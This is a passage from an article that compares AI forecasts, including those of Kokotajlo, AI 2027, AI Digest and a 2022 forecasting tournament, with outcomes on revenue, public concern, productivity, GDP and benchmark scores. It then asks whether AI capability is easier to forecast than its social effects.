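| Kokotajlo in 2021, on regular chatbot users in 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Billions, by his own estimate |
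| AI 2027, on personal-assistant agents in 2025 | Little use | Little use |
| AI Digest participants, on Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Annualised revenue is a recent month's income multiplied up to a full year.)

The revenue result counts against the view that adoption will be slow at every stage. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure, participants who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

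Revenue only partly measures how widely AI has spread, because a few software firms that use AI heavily can account for much of it. Forecasters now also use revenue to predict capability. In one of its methods, the AI Futures Project assumes that the leading company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI ability, then estimates what revenue would accompany automated coding. The team acknowledges that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power a company reserves for customers. But the method can't reveal a gap between ability and adoption, because it is built on a steady link between them.

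The public, meanwhile, reacted less than forecasters expected. Some AI Digest participants thought job losses and safety fears would push concern above 5%. The AI 2027 team also made its largest numerical error in forecasting public attention, although the team suspects it chose a poor survey. A plot in which crowds protest and politicians panic depends on people noticing what is happening, and so far they have been slower to notice than the scenario writers imagined.

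None of these numbers measures the deep changes to organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to measure how much AI speeds up software work. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made work 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, probably an underestimate because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. When asked in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. AI's speed-up of research was behind the schedule AI 2027 predicted, mainly because its team now believes AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

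Economic growth is also hard to interpret. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that AI would have no effect on GDP growth in 2026, and now cites that prediction as a sign he was too cautious about adoption. Murphy and colleagues quote an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom produced roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. Most of that contribution came from investment in equipment and software. Building data centres raises GDP immediately, whether or not the firms that rent them reorganise their work.

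Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's test scores but greatly overestimated progress in some technologies that need large physical plants. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Together with Kokotajlo's error about chip factories, this suggests that people who follow a technology closely can be too hopeful about how soon others will build it at scale.

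### Whether capability is easier to forecast

Authors may build scenarios on capability simply because they can predict it better than its social effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves believe. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay fits that pattern, and at first sight the AI Digest results do too. The median participant expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. The same participants were wrong about revenue by a factor of almost two and about public concern by a factor of three.

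However, this comparison makes the forecasts of test scores look too accurate, because a score can't exceed 100% and revenue has no such limit. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, participants expected AI to score 62% and it scored 82%, a moderate error of 20 points. But that means they expected AI to fail 38% of the tasks and it failed only 18%, so they were wrong about the failure rate by a factor of two, about the same as for revenue.

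Capability forecasts can also fail badly when one component is wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of earlier forecasts by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. They came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the lower rate and 243-fold at the higher one.

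Capability forecasters do have more data than people forecasting real-world effects. New models come out every few months, and researchers run them all on the same tests, so there is usually a trend to extend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Epoch AI thinks AI Digest's participants did worse on real-world effects partly because they had fewer good figures, and recommends collecting more.

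An author who wants to make dated, checkable predictions has a good reason to focus on AI capability, even without a taste for drama or a stake in an AI company, because capability is easier to measure. The AI 2027 team could grade 15 numerical predictions within a year of publication. To grade a scenario about hospitals, its author would need to know how many hospitals had changed their procedures because of AI, and for most countries nobody publishes that figure.
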